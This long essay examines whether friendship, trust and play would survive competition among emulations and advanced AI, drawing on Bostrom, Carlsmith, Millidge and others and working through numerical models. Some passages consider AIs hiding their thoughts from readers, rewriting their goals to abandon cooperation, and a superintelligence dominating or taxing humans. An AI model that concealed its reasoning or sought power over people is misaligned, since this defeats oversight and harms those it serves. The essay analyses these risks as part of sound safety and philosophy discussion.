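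How much a learner loses depends on how much the world changes. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) calculates the smallest worst-case losses a learner can guarantee. If the total amount of change stays fixed however long the game lasts, playing a thousand times as long multiplies losses by about a hundred. If payouts keep changing at the same rate, losses grow in proportion to the number of plays. These figures measure lost winnings, not time spent exploring, but changing payouts give learners a reason to discard old information and explore more.

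Competition can keep the odds changing. A company that finds a profitable product attracts imitators, and a chess player with a successful opening soon meets opponents who have studied it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the payouts to hurt the gambler. Any gambler who follows a predictable rule can do badly there, but one who chooses partly at random can limit the damage.

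Computer scientists call problems of this kind continual reinforcement learning, which Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. *Position* (2026) argues that AI systems in use should often keep learning, because none of the strategies they can reach is good enough to stop at. A mind too small to hold a perfect strategy for its world has to keep searching, however much it knows.

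So Yudkowsky's picture of endless repetition fits a mind with no rivals in a stable world much better than a mind with many competitors. Animals seem to follow a similar pattern. Parrots and dogs, which learn a lot over long lives, appear to suffer from boredom more than spiders do. But even if exploration is always useful, a mind doesn't have to enjoy it. A learner that forgets old results or chooses at random can do so by calculation. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who play the best video game ever made, forever, while unconscious AIs search for a better one.

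The slot machine example also leaves out the kind of exploration that Chu and Schulz noticed in children, who invent new problems when they play instead of choosing from a fixed list. If important discoveries come from problems that nobody had a reason to pose, a mind that explored only for known rewards could miss them. This is a better argument for playful behaviour than the changing odds are, but it has the same limit. Researchers already build AI agents that set their own goals and can learn when outside rewards are rare, but this doesn't show whether the agents have any fun.

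### Dancing as a costly signal

Even if software did all the exploring, people might still dance and tell jokes to impress each other. A peacock's tail impresses peahens because only a fit peacock can survive with such a handicap. In the same way, dancing well all night shows good health, and being quick with a joke shows a quick mind.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that signals of this kind could preserve play and art. Many animal displays exist to attract mates, but emulations could reproduce by copying themselves. Auditing could also make many signals unnecessary.

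A small example shows how auditing would do this. Suppose being thought fit is worth 4 to anyone, and dancing all night is a burden of 2 to a fit person and 6 to an unfit person. Fit people gain 2 overall by dancing, while unfit people would lose 2, so only the fit dance. If an honest auditor certifies fit people for a fee of 0.5, they can gain 3.5 without dancing. Once everyone relies on certificates, fit people keep dancing only if their enjoyment outweighs the burden of 2.

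Some costly signals would survive because no auditor could inspect the quality being signaled, or because nobody trusted the auditors. But these might not be the signals worth having. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. Street gangs signal toughness through violence. Competition for status could therefore continue forever and produce only what Bostrom compares to a toad's croak, rather than a nightingale's song.

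Dancing also has value apart from signalling. A couple who dance in their kitchen with the curtains drawn are hardly advertising their health to anyone. They would still have their own reason to dance even if the auditor removed one of the reasons their ancestors evolved to love it.

### Whether efficient work could be fun

Minds could also keep their enjoyment if it made them better workers. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers an economy in which the owners of capital employ emulations and could set their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. The workers' happiness would depend on which mood was most productive, so they wouldn't necessarily be miserable working constantly and never seeing loved ones, even if the thought of such a life might make a person today miserable.

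People today are mostly fairly happy, rating their happiness at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys. This might suggest that moderate happiness helps minds function, but what helped hunter-gatherers might not help modified emulations. Cheerfulness may have evolved because it made people popular by showing that they were healthy and had good prospects. Happy workers might also be more prone to fanciful ideas that their employers don't want. The most productive mood might be an anxious determination not to make mistakes. In the worst case Bostrom imagines, work feels like running on a steep treadmill for 49 years, with no break before death.

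In the hopeful case, people work best in a state of "joyful eagerness". Emulations would have no illnesses, and virtual scenery costs very little, so they could work in mountaintop palaces or beside blue lagoons. Bostrom does not say which case is more likely, and recommends making sure that somebody could step in if things went badly. Later AI systems might not need pleasure or pain, because another kind of motivation might work better.

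Even in the hopeful case, the workers might be happy without having much fun. Eager workers would enjoy being absorbed in their tasks, as Oh and Pham's theory requires, but they might not feel any release, because they would never stop working and their owners would have chosen what they enjoy to suit the job. Their life could still be pleasant, and much better than the treadmill, but it would have little room for play like that of the child who walked round the spiral five times.

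### Games when nothing needs doing

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that people could describe without mentioning the rules, such as getting a golf ball into a hole. The rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching that goal, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in, and players accept the rules because they make the game possible. Chu and Schulz similarly describe games as arbitrary rewards that players achieve with unnecessary effort.

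Games defined like this are unusually hard to automate. A machine can put the ball in the hole, but it can't play the round for the golfer. Interest in chess, for example, has grown since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. Better chess machines gave people a stronger opponent and teacher without taking away their reason to play.

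Suits went further and argued that in a utopia where machines met every need, playing games would be the only thing left to do. Someone who built houses there, when perfect houses were already available, would be treating carpentry as a game. A scientist who rediscovered facts that computers already held would be doing the same with science. But the Grasshopper, the book's main character, also foresaw that most people might not think life was worth living if they believed they were doing nothing useful.

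In the 2006 article "Games and the Good", the philosopher Thomas Hurka defended the more modest claim that playing games well is one good thing among others. Hurka argued that difficult achievements are valuable in themselves, especially when they require fitting many steps into a complex plan. Winning at chess takes this sort of planning, and because the final position of the pieces has no value of its own, all the value of the achievement comes from how the player got there. A computer that announced the best moves would therefore spoil the game even while helping the player to win.

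Difficulty alone cannot make an activity worthwhile, since counting every blade of grass in a park would be hard but a poor way to spend a year. Hurka's emphasis on complexity helps explain why, because counting takes patience but little planning. But a doctor who cures a patient achieves something a chess player doesn't, because the patient gets well. If machines cured everyone, doctors could still practise medicine as a game, with simulated patients and no help from the computer. The game would still be difficult, but their skill would no longer benefit someone else.

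Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines how serious this loss would be. The Economist's article describes first a "post-scarcity" world, where machines do all economically valuable work at almost no cost, and then a "post-instrumental" world, where they are also better than people at tasks people might expect to keep for themselves, such as bringing up children. Bostrom thinks most people would still enjoy things that are good in themselves. If life became too easy, they could set themselves challenges, perhaps by settling a new planet and trying to rebuild civilisation from scratch. Some would still compete for status, which technology cannot give to everyone.

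These challenges would be partly artificial. The settlers could fail to build a working bridge, but if they fell ill, better technology could presumably rescue them at once. They would need to agree not to use it, or not to use it too soon. Similarly, many people already climb mountains that have a railway to the top, and they don't usually feel that the railway makes the climb pointless. It is harder to say whether they would feel the same if every mountain had a railway and nobody had ever needed to climb.

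The Economist's article also describes Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who lives forever in a virtual world and gets terribly bored. He responds by redesigning his own interests, taking up higher mathematics, then opera, and eventually becoming fascinated by table legs. He never runs out of fun, because he can make himself enjoy anything. But a mind that can do this could just as easily choose to love one table leg forever, and it has no need to look for anything worth enjoying.

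## How competition could remove drives that no longer pay

A drive that has lost its use won't necessarily disappear. As with the extra length of Spiegelman's RNA, competition removes it only if keeping it is a disadvantage for long enough. How long this takes depends largely on how fast minds can copy themselves. It won't happen at all if minds that love friendship or fun can compete as hard as minds that don't.

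### What selection needs

In a large population of emulated coffee traders, most might give up a little work to have dinner with friends, while a few might have no wish to. For those few to take over, the traders must differ in how much they want friends, their copies must inherit the difference, and the ones who don't want friends must keep multiplying faster than the rest.

The population would probably contain both types from the start. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today, if they became emulations, would make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to become fitter competitors. Inheritance would be much more reliable than in families, because a workaholic's copy starts out as a workaholic, whereas a workaholic's children may turn out idle. The difference in growth is the least certain condition, because it has to last. A trader who skips dinners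 with friends may gain this year but lose a cargo next year that a friend's warning would have saved.

Suppose that friendless traders do have a lasting advantage of 1 per cent per generation. For every 100 copies that a group of sociable traders leaves, an equally large group of friendless traders leaves 101. If there is one friendless trader for every million sociable ones at the start, the ratio after t generations is

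1.01^t / 1,000,000.

The two types are equally common when 1.01^t reaches 1,000,000. This happens when t = ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01), or after about 1,390 generations.

| Advantage per generation | Generations until the types are equal | If a generation takes 25 years | If a generation takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,820 | 346,000 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 1,390 | 35,000 years | 3.8 years |
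| 10% | 145 | 3,600 years | 5 months |

For most of that time, nobody would notice much. With a 1 per cent advantage and daily copying, the friendless traders make up less than 1 per cent of the population for the first two and a half years. They then reach half in only fifteen months, and 99 per cent in fifteen more.

Daily copying is a reasonable assumption, since Bostrom suggests that a population of emulations could double in days or less. But fast copying speeds up the takeover only if the 1 per cent advantage applies to every generation. If skipping dinners makes a line of traders grow 1 per cent more in a year, the takeover needs about 1,390 years, however often they copy themselves. The new type could also die out by chance. In standard models where the number of copies varies at random, a single trader with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting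 line, so the new type might have to arise dozens of times before it spread.

### Why human tastes have lasted so far

The survival of parties and long dinners in rich, competitive economies is weak evidence that competition does them no harm, given Bostrom's idea that human nature is in an evolutionary disequilibrium, with tastes that fit an earlier world. Most people don't want as many children as they could raise, and children take many years to grow up. Partly for these reasons, economies have grown faster than populations for about two centuries, and people have had income to spare for whatever they enjoy.

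Neither of these brakes would slow emulations that wanted to copy themselves. If they copied themselves without limit, the supply of hardware could not keep up, and their average income would fall until they could barely pay for the machines they ran on. (Around 1800, the economist Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about workers' wages.) Small expenses would then matter much more. An emulation that earns 100 a month and pays 60 for hardware can easily spend 2 on its friends. If hardware costs 99, spending the same 2 leaves it unable to pay for the hardware it needs to keep running.

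Cultural change could end the disequilibrium sooner than genetic change, because values can spread when the people who hold them have more children. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women had nine children on average, according to a 1953 study. The Hutterites also live communally and share their property, so a fast-growing group can be very sociable. Their example gives no reason to think that the values that spread fastest are unfriendly.

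### Extinction or a shrinking share

When Bostrom says that one type of agent might outcompete another, this can mean that the losers run out of resources and die out, or that they survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling. Suppose a million sociable traders keep their own territory while a friendless population elsewhere grows from a million to a billion. The traders' share of the total population falls from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, even though their numbers and social lives haven't changed.

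Bostrom would still call this outcome a disaster, because the friendless population uses up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported far more lives worth living. Someone who cares only about the people who exist, and not about good lives that never begin, might disagree. Bostrom's other worry applies either way, because a small group may not be able to stop much more powerful neighbours from taking its property, and a falling share could then turn into extinction.

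Ecologists normally expect the less efficient of two species to die out if both need exactly the same resources. Bostrom points out that intelligent agents, unlike plants, can form alliances. Some sociable traders might join the winning side early and bargain for permanent protection, especially if technology let both sides prove they would keep their word.

### Moloch

Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known popular account of this worry, which it names after a god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed children. It describes "multipolar traps", in which people compete for one thing and anyone can get ahead by sacrificing something else that they all value. Once a few have done so, the others have to follow or lose, until everyone has made the sacrifice and no one is ahead. *Moloch Hasn't Won* summarises fourteen of Alexander's examples, including fishermen who would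 all benefit if everyone used filters but cannot punish those who don't. Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have kept such traps in check, and that technology will weaken all three.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Perfect Competition* that perfect competition would destroy all value except whatever people were competing for. He argued that the world still contains much of value, so competition must be imperfect. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we are already caught in the traps. It is less reassuring about the future, because competition may have been imperfect for the reasons Bostrom gives, and emulations could make those reasons no longer apply.

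### Races that agreement can stop, and handicaps that it can't

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addressed the same worry in a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?* He accepts that people will eventually be unable to compete with advanced AI as workers, but doesn't think this means human values will lose. Parents can direct a security guard to protect the children they value, and the children don't need to be good at fighting burglars. In the same way, the two coffee traders could leave their business to AI agents and spend the profits on longer dinners, so their friendship would no longer have to help them trade.

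Carlsmith finds this picture strange. It also depends on engineers learning how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Even if they succeeded, the values that the AI systems served might be a disadvantage in competition. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay doesn't separate this problem clearly enough from races that leave every competitor worse off.

Suppose two groups each own 100 units of resources and race to claim a new region containing another 200. Each gets a share of the region in proportion to what it spends on the race, and each wants to own as much as possible at the end. Each does best by spending 50, so they split the region equally and each finishes with 150. If they had agreed to split it without racing, each would have finished with 200. Both groups want that agreement, so they only need a way to make and enforce it. Carlsmith is optimistic that agreements will prevent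 many races of this kind.

If one group is instead a power-maximiser that wants new territory and doesn't care what it uses up to get it, it spends all 100 of its units. The other group's best response is to spend about 41, which wins it 59 units of the new region and leaves it with about 117 in total. The power-maximiser takes the remaining 141 units of the region. The other group can't do better by copying this strategy, because if it also spent everything, it would finish with only 100.

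Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts", a word he later regretted because it suggests pests. He argues that no agreement can stop them, because they want what everyone else is trying to avoid. In this model, that is true only if the power-maximiser values the burning or the fighting itself. If it only wants territory, it would rather receive 150 units peacefully than race for 141, and the other group would then finish with 150 instead of 117. This agreement would reduce the waste, but the other group would still be at a disadvantage, because the power-maximiser would get three quarters of the region and have 100 unspent units for the next race.

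It isn't clear that such rivals will exist. Carlsmith concedes that it is a little unfair to search through every possible set of values for one that beats your own, since real competitors may have scruples and weaknesses too. There is also no single ranking of competitors, because who wins depends on the setting, as when a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Still, Carlsmith sees a steady pressure towards power-maximising values, because agents who start to want growth for its own sake may gain a slight edge over those who want it for some further purpose. People may have come to love their allies for their own sake through a similar process, in which a means became an end.

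### Postponing dinner until the race is over

Agents who love friendship can postpone enjoying it. They can work as hard as their rivals, copy whatever methods succeed, and spend what they earn on dinners and games once they are safe. In the calculation about emulated traders, the friendless type spread only because the sociable traders gave up 1 per cent of their growth in each generation. If the sociable traders postpone their dinners, both types grow at the same rate and the friendless type stays at one in a million.

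This idea is called "strategy-stealing", after a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the player who goes second can't have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow the same method, since an extra mark never does any harm. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano discusses a similar argument about AI, which he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources, and AI systems with different goals control the other 1 per cent. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI systems do, by symmetry each should end up with the same share as the AI systems, and people as a whole should keep their 99 per cent.

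Postponing pleasure answers the simplest version of the worry, in which shortsighted pleasure-seekers lose to hard workers. But if the sociable traders go back to their dinners while friendless rivals are still competing, they will be at a disadvantage again. They need to wait until the competition ends, or at least until they reach a position they can defend with few resources. Space might provide one, because attackers would have to send their forces over enormous distances. One reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated a chance of about 80 per cent that defenders would have the advantage in space, although Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this.

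Agents who put off satisfying their values for many generations have to make sure their successors still share those values. *Will Values and Competition Decouple?* makes this its main reply to strategy-stealing. Competitors have to keep designing improved successors, and checking that a new kind of mind shares the old one's values takes effort. Agents who are happy for almost any successor to gain power can skip the checks and expand faster. The essay compares them to countries that founded colonies without ensuring their loyalty. Many of the colonies broke away, but some became very powerful and spread much of the parent country's culture.

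Some numbers show how awkward this is for agents who care about friendship. Suppose careful traders give up 1 per cent of their growth per generation to check their successors, and every successor goes on wanting friends. Careless traders skip the checks, and in each generation one successor in 200 permanently stops wanting friends. If the two lines start out equal, the careless line is about a million times as large after 1,390 generations. Only about one in a thousand of its members still wants friends, yet these outnumber the whole careful line by about 950 to one. Carelessness has produced far more sociable traders and a far less sociable world. (If one successor in 50 changed instead, the careless line would leave hardly any sociable traders at all for each careful one.)

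Computers could make some of this checking very easy. Bostrom expects that emulations could avoid copying errors by confirming that a copy is identical to the original before running it. But agents that only allowed identical copies would never improve, so they would fall behind those that did. A designer might try to keep an AI system's goals in a separate part of the program and upgrade only the rest. According to the essay, however, today's powerful systems are too messy to divide this way, and leaving a component labelled "goals" untouched doesn't guarantee that the system will keep pursuing those goals.

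The essay estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, a chance of 30 per cent or more that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. It also points out that this pressure would handicap anyone with definite wishes about the distant future, good or bad, including fanatics. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have to check its successors just as carefully as one that wanted friendship.

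### What honest, friendly and playful agents can't copy

Some values rule out certain winning strategies, even for agents who plan to act on those values later. Carlsmith's examples include strategies that involve lying or stealing. These are a special problem for trust, because an agent can't postpone being trustworthy the way it can postpone a holiday. A trader who cheats while planning to reform is untrustworthy in the meantime.

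The size of this handicap depends on how often cheating is profitable. A large enough deposit removes the handicap. Honest traders are most exposed under medium enforcement, the level at which honesty died out in the model by Bohnet and colleagues. Strong substitutes for trust could therefore protect trustworthy people from competition, even while giving them fewer chances to show that they are trustworthy.

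Skilled persuaders could also change what people want before they have a chance to spend what they saved, and some values may be easier to spread than others. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact with outsiders. A hermit would lose little by this, but people who value friendship and trust would give up part of what they wanted to protect. Trusting people may also be easier to manipulate.

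Friendship also makes an agent vulnerable, because an enemy can threaten its friends. A power-maximiser whose members are all replaceable copies doesn't have this weakness. Similarly, Carlsmith mentions that good values may require protecting frail biological humans, which a rival without such concerns doesn't have to do.

Even concern for a rival can be a weakness. A critic of strategy-stealing illustrates this with a game in which two players, Ann and Bob, compete for a prize and have the same moves. Ann goes first, then Bob, and each can press a button, surrender or pass. Pressing the button gives that player a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both players. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

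| Outcome | Worth to Ann | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann wins | 3 | 0 |
| Bob wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both are ruined | 0 | 0 |

If Ann passes, Bob will press the button, because pressing gives him a 60 per cent chance of 3, worth 1.8, while not pressing gives him an even chance, worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 1.2 to Ann (60 per cent of 2), pressing the button herself is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. She surrenders, and Bob wins without pressing the button. Ann can't use the same threat against him, because ruin is no worse for Bob than losing. Her position is weaker because she would be fairly content for Bob to win, an attitude close to the goodwill that friends have for each other.

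Fun is easier to postpone than friendship or honesty, because it involves no promises and doesn't depend on one particular person. But competition could threaten fun in a different way if the most productive emulations turn out to be the anxious workers on Bostrom's treadmill. Agents who valued fun could match such a workforce only by creating millions of anxious workers of their own, each living the kind of life those agents were competing to prevent.

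Efforts to keep values stable could also reduce fun. *Will Values and Competition Decouple?* observes that people may avoid new experiences for fear that these will change their values, as when religious believers worry that learning new things will weaken their faith. Much of what people find fun is new to them, so agents who wanted to be sure of still valuing fun in the distant future might have to avoid many fun experiences until then.

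Trust, friendship and fun are hard to measure, so engineers may find it easier to build AI systems that pursue something they can count, such as clicks or completed deals. The number of completed deals is a reasonable measure of confidence but a poor one of trust. An AI system meant to promote friendship might get friends to send each other more messages without bringing them closer. If so, AI systems would serve people who wanted money better than people who wanted friends.

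Other handicaps affect friendship, trust and fun no more than they affect other values. Agents who stop to think before a race for territory may lose ground to those who rush in, whatever they would have decided. Bostrom adds that a million people might all want there to be friendship and play in the far future, while each leaves it to the others to contribute. People look after their own friendships because they enjoy the benefits themselves, whereas the friendships of strangers a million years from now are a public good, to which individuals acting separately will tend to contribute too little. An agreement that everyone contributes could solve that problem, just as an agreement could prevent a race.

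### Feelings that nobody has used for a thousand generations

Postponement can succeed only if the feelings are still there at the end. Bostrom suggests that some eudaemonic agents might survive a long struggle but lose their eudaemonic inclinations, or have to suppress them forever to stay competitive. Groups that expected to lose if they kept enjoying themselves could also cut back in advance, causing almost at once the changes that selection would take a long time to produce.

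Suppression may also fail to make the sociable traders fully competitive. A trader who longs for company and resists the longing is probably a little less productive than one who never feels it. If resisting slows growth by only 0.1 per cent per generation, a friendless type that starts at one in a million would still become as numerous as the sociable type after 38 years of daily copying. Both types would behave identically during those years, and neither would socialise. To avoid being overtaken, the sociable traders would have to make suppression effortless, and it would then be hard to say how their wish for friends differs from having no such wish.

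Individual friendships would suffer even without selection, because two traders who put off their dinners for 1,390 generations of copying and redesign would have no recent history to share. They might remember being friends, but each would have changed in ways the other had never seen. The pleasure of a good joke or a difficult game depends less on any one relationship, so it might return more easily.

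An emulated trader could protect its feelings in a way that no human ancestor could, by storing a copy of itself before the race began and having it restored afterward with its love of friends intact. But successors who no longer wanted friends would have little reason to spend resources on reviving someone who did. The original trader could put part of its wealth into a smart contract that paid out only to the restored copy, though this would work only if its successors never learned how to break the contract.

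## Whether competition would recreate friendship and play

Competition produced friendship and play, which is a reason to doubt that it destroys them. People inherited both from ancestors who competed for food, mates and safety over millions of years, usually with little to spare. Millidge based the December 2025 keynote on this, and suggested that competing AI systems might evolve something similar.

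### What hard competition has produced so far

Competition does not always make things alike. Plankton face about as much competition as anything alive, in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the others, and a great many remain. Millidge gives several reasons. Energy that an organism uses for armour can't go to speed, so no species can be best at everything, and putting more energy into one ability usually brings diminishing gains. Each new species creates openings for others, such as parasites. Success also attracts enemies, because whatever specialises in attacking the most common species has plenty to eat. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Something similar happens in politics, where weaker parties unite against whoever is winning.

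Plankton presumably have no values, so they show only that variety can survive. The argument about values starts from cooperation. People who fight alone lose to groups, so competition favours groups, which need drives such as affection and anger at cheats to hold them together. Millidge thinks even envy helps, by stopping any one member from becoming too powerful for the rest to restrain. Cultures then built more abstract values, such as duty, honour and charity, on top of these drives. Liberalism let people with different beliefs work together, and in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries liberal societies outcompeted most others. Many mammals show affection and play, and cooperation has evolved many times. AIs that faced the same problems might therefore arrive at similar solutions, much as eyes evolved separately in several groups of animals.

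Similar solutions can still differ a lot. One reader of the talk imagined tool-using, sociable omnivores whose social instincts were as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another noted that affection ranges from merely associating a companion with food to seeking the companion out, feeling better for the company and trying to further the companion's interests. AIs might evolve the weakest form of affection without ever coming close to the strongest.

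A third reader compared the talk's argument to a mistake that Yudkowsky once attributed to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI whose goal was to get better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Science does help with compression, since a law of physics can summarise thousands of observations. But the AI could do far better by building a device that produced encrypted strings of zeros and then revealed the key. The data would look random until the key was revealed, and could then be compressed to almost nothing. Similarly, friendship may have been better than solitude for apes without being the best option for an AI. An AI that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself and doesn't need to look for allies.

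In reply, Millidge mostly agreed that no natural force reliably produces goodness. This leaves the claim that competition can produce things people call good, as it did in human evolution. Whether it would do so again depends on the circumstances.

### The circumstances in which cooperation pays

Millidge names six conditions under which cooperative values tend to evolve: roughly equal power, gains from trade, the possibility of cheating, memory and reputation, good communication, and limited computing power. Advanced AIs would meet some of these much more easily than others.

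Equal power matters because a dictator doesn't need allies, but the equality can be quite rough. Suppose ten AIs have 10 units of strength each and an eleventh has 30. The eleventh could beat any one of the others but would lose to four of them together, so it still has to bargain. It could ignore them all only if it had more than 100 units. Millidge expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns, which would make such a lead hard to reach. Nobody knows whether that is right, and even if it is, the rough equality would be among AIs, with humans far behind.

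Even AIs with very narrow goals could probably gain from trading with each other. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have less to offer each other than two people do, because people want many things at different times. But the two AIs can at least gain by not fighting. If they are equally strong, and a war over 100 tonnes of steel would waste 20, each can expect 40 tonnes from fighting and 50 from splitting the steel evenly. However, this cooperation needs only a truce, and it gives neither AI much reason to grow fond of the other.

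AIs should be able to keep a record of bad behavior indefinitely, whereas a person who behaved badly 60 years ago may benefit because everyone has forgotten. AIs also needn't grow old, so they could go on dealing with each other without a known last round in which cheating is safe. But a reputation is useful only if an agent's past behavior is a guide to its future behavior, and an AI that can rewrite its goals overnight may have a spotless record and no intention of continuing to cooperate.

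AIs might communicate so well that they stop being separate individuals. People have to put their thoughts into words, while AIs might pass their internal states to each other directly, with some translation if their designs differed. Millidge suggests that two AIs might then stop trading and merge, pooling their goals. Empires have always had trouble growing because a ruler who sends out a general has to worry that the general will try to take the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. The result might be vast minds made of many smaller ones, as animals are made of cells, with rebellious parts acting like cancer. The smaller minds would cooperate extensively, but this cooperation, like that between liver cells, need not involve friendship.

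The speed of light limits how far minds could merge. Light takes several minutes to cross a structure built around a star, so a mind that size might have only one thought every few minutes. Alpha Centauri is more than four light years away, so a mind there would have to do most of its thinking alone and might gradually come to want different things. Separate minds would therefore probably survive at great distances, though messages between them would take years.

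### When nobody can cheat

If AIs can read each other's thoughts, the condition they seem most likely to fail is that cheating must be possible. Millidge calls a world without deception or betrayal a utopia "in some sense", but concedes that the many human values that guard against cheating would lose their purpose there. This concession supports the worry about smart contracts, even though it comes from the optimistic case.

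The concession is most damaging for trust, serious for friendship and nearly irrelevant to fun, because some drives would lose more of their usefulness than others. Anger at cheats, suspicion and guilt would have almost no practical use. Envy would keep some of its function, since an agent can become dangerously powerful without cheating anyone. Affection helps people choose reliable partners and moves them to help in a crisis, but mind-reading would be a better way to choose partners, and an enforceable agreement could secure the help. Mind-reading would hardly affect curiosity and play, because knowing exactly what every other mind intends doesn't reveal which drug will work or what lies on an unexplored planet.

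Mind-reading may also stay imperfect. An AI with something to hide has a reason to make its thoughts hard to read, and others have a reason to get better at reading them. As long as both sides kept adapting, it would still be useful to know whom to trust. Hoping for this is awkward, though, because anybody worried about dangerous AI would want its thoughts to be readable.

### Caring, habit and calculation

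Limited computing power matters because many moral rules work as shortcuts. Stealing usually leads to retaliation, and following a rule against it is easier than calculating the consequences each time. An AI with enough computing power could work out the exceptions. Millidge accepts that such an AI would have no values in the usual philosophical sense and would only keep calculating the best time to cheat, though the answer might be never. Among equally capable AIs, this calculation would be hard to do perfectly because each would have to predict others as clever as itself, so they would probably still need shortcuts.

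The reader who brought up Schmidhuber thinks shortcuts are not enough, and distinguishes three kinds of cooperator:

- someone who cares about a friend for the friend's own sake
- someone who worked out some time ago that friendly behaviour pays, and has carried on out of habit
- someone who works it out afresh every time.

Only an agent that cares about its ally is a friend. One that cooperates from habit may take a little longer to betray an ally than one that calculates whether to cooperate, but it is not a friend either. Millidge's talk uses the term "amortised inference", which means storing the result of a calculation for later use. A reader objects that this doesn't distinguish caring from habit.

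People drop habits easily when circumstances change, even without superintelligence. As a child, the reader learned to ask parents for lifts, and stopped once this no longer worked well. After five years of using one kind of appointment calendar, the reader switched when someone suggested a better one. The reader also notes that someone who has walked the same way for decades will walk differently as soon as they put on high heels. If AIs learned to be friendly only because it benefited them, they could unlearn it just as quickly.

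Habit and caring aren't always clearly separate in people. Many colleagues start out useful to each other and become friends, but people already have a drive that turns familiarity into affection. As another reader of the talk put it, friendship comes first and leads to cooperation, which is different from cooperation leading to friendship. A mind without that drive might work with the same partner for a thousand years and never come to care about it.

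### A bribe to betray a partner

To see when the difference would matter, suppose a rival offers a coffee trader a bribe to reveal a long-standing partner's secret. Revealing it would cost the partner 30 and end the partnership, which is worth 18 to the trader. A trader who cares about the partner might weigh the partner's losses half as heavily as their own. The table shows the bribe each kind of trader would need, first while the partnership is profitable and then after the partner has become too ill to work.

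| Trader | Partnership still worth 18 | Partnership worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates each time | More than 18 | Any bribe at all |
| Cooperates from habit | More than 18, after reconsidering the habit | Any bribe at all, after reconsidering the habit |
| Cares about the partner | More than 33 | More than 15 |

The three behave identically when no one offers a bribe. Once the partner falls ill, the first two will sell the secret for a penny. The third would also sell it for a high enough price, though some real friends never would. But the third's price no longer depends on what the partner can do in return.

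The trader who cares turns down bribes that the others would accept, but caring can also be an advantage, as guilt is in Frank's theory. A partner who could tell the three traders apart would rather share secrets with the one who is hardest to bribe. *Friendship is transactional, unconditional friendship is insurance* describes loyalty as mutual insurance, and insurance is worth little if the insurer can decide whether to pay after the accident. Selection could therefore favour people who help a friend in trouble without recalculating whether it benefits them. Mind-reading would strengthen this effect, because a loyal AI could show a partner exactly how loyal it was. This may be the most likely way for competition to recreate friendship.

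Other AIs could copy the advantage, though. An AI could permanently install a rule against revealing its partner's secrets and let the partner inspect the rule. The AI would then be as reliable as a friend at keeping secrets, but not in cases the rule didn't cover, such as whether to sit with the partner in hospital. To be equally reliable everywhere, it might have to install something much broader, such as a permanent concern for how things go for the partner. If it gave that concern weight for the partner's own sake, it would be hard to deny that it cared in the sense the reader had in mind, though this wouldn't settle whether it felt anything.

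### Who the friends would be

Even if AIs formed real bonds with each other, they might leave people out. One reader could easily imagine an economy of machines with something like trust, reputation, affection and play, but saw no good reason to expect it to include humans, or even machines capable of experience. Companies also have reputations and make agreements, but the reader would consider a world of only companies dead.

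Human history is discouraging for the weak. Another reader observed that competition led people of similar power to cooperate, while humans have mostly treated other animals badly. Dogs are one exception. Many owners nurse an old dog that will never be useful to them, because affection isn't limited to those who can repay it. An AI might likewise become fond of others who had nothing to offer if it truly cared about its partners, but not if it only calculated their usefulness.

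The self-interest of the strong might still give the weak some protection. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple economic model to argue that a self-interested superintelligent AI would often stop short of taking everything. If people could leave for a rival AI's territory, each AI would have to treat them well enough to keep them. If they were trapped with a single AI, it would still benefit from what they produced, so it would tax them rather than take all they had. Both arguments depend on people producing something worth having, which may not last if AIs can do all the work more cheaply. Neither argument requires the AI to feel affection for people, so this kind of protection could exist without friendship.

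Carlsmith has similar doubts about love and cooperation. He describes a general suspicion that when strong selection favors only one of two distinct things, they eventually stop occurring together, even if they once did. Power and goodness may be such a pair. He finds some possible exceptions promising. Consciousness might come with any mind able to reflect on itself. Beauty is less certain, because evolution made gazelles graceful, but competition also produces missiles and factories, which he doesn't find especially beautiful. On love and friendship, he thinks competition might reward being nice to others "a little bit", but notes that people aren't nice to the weak.

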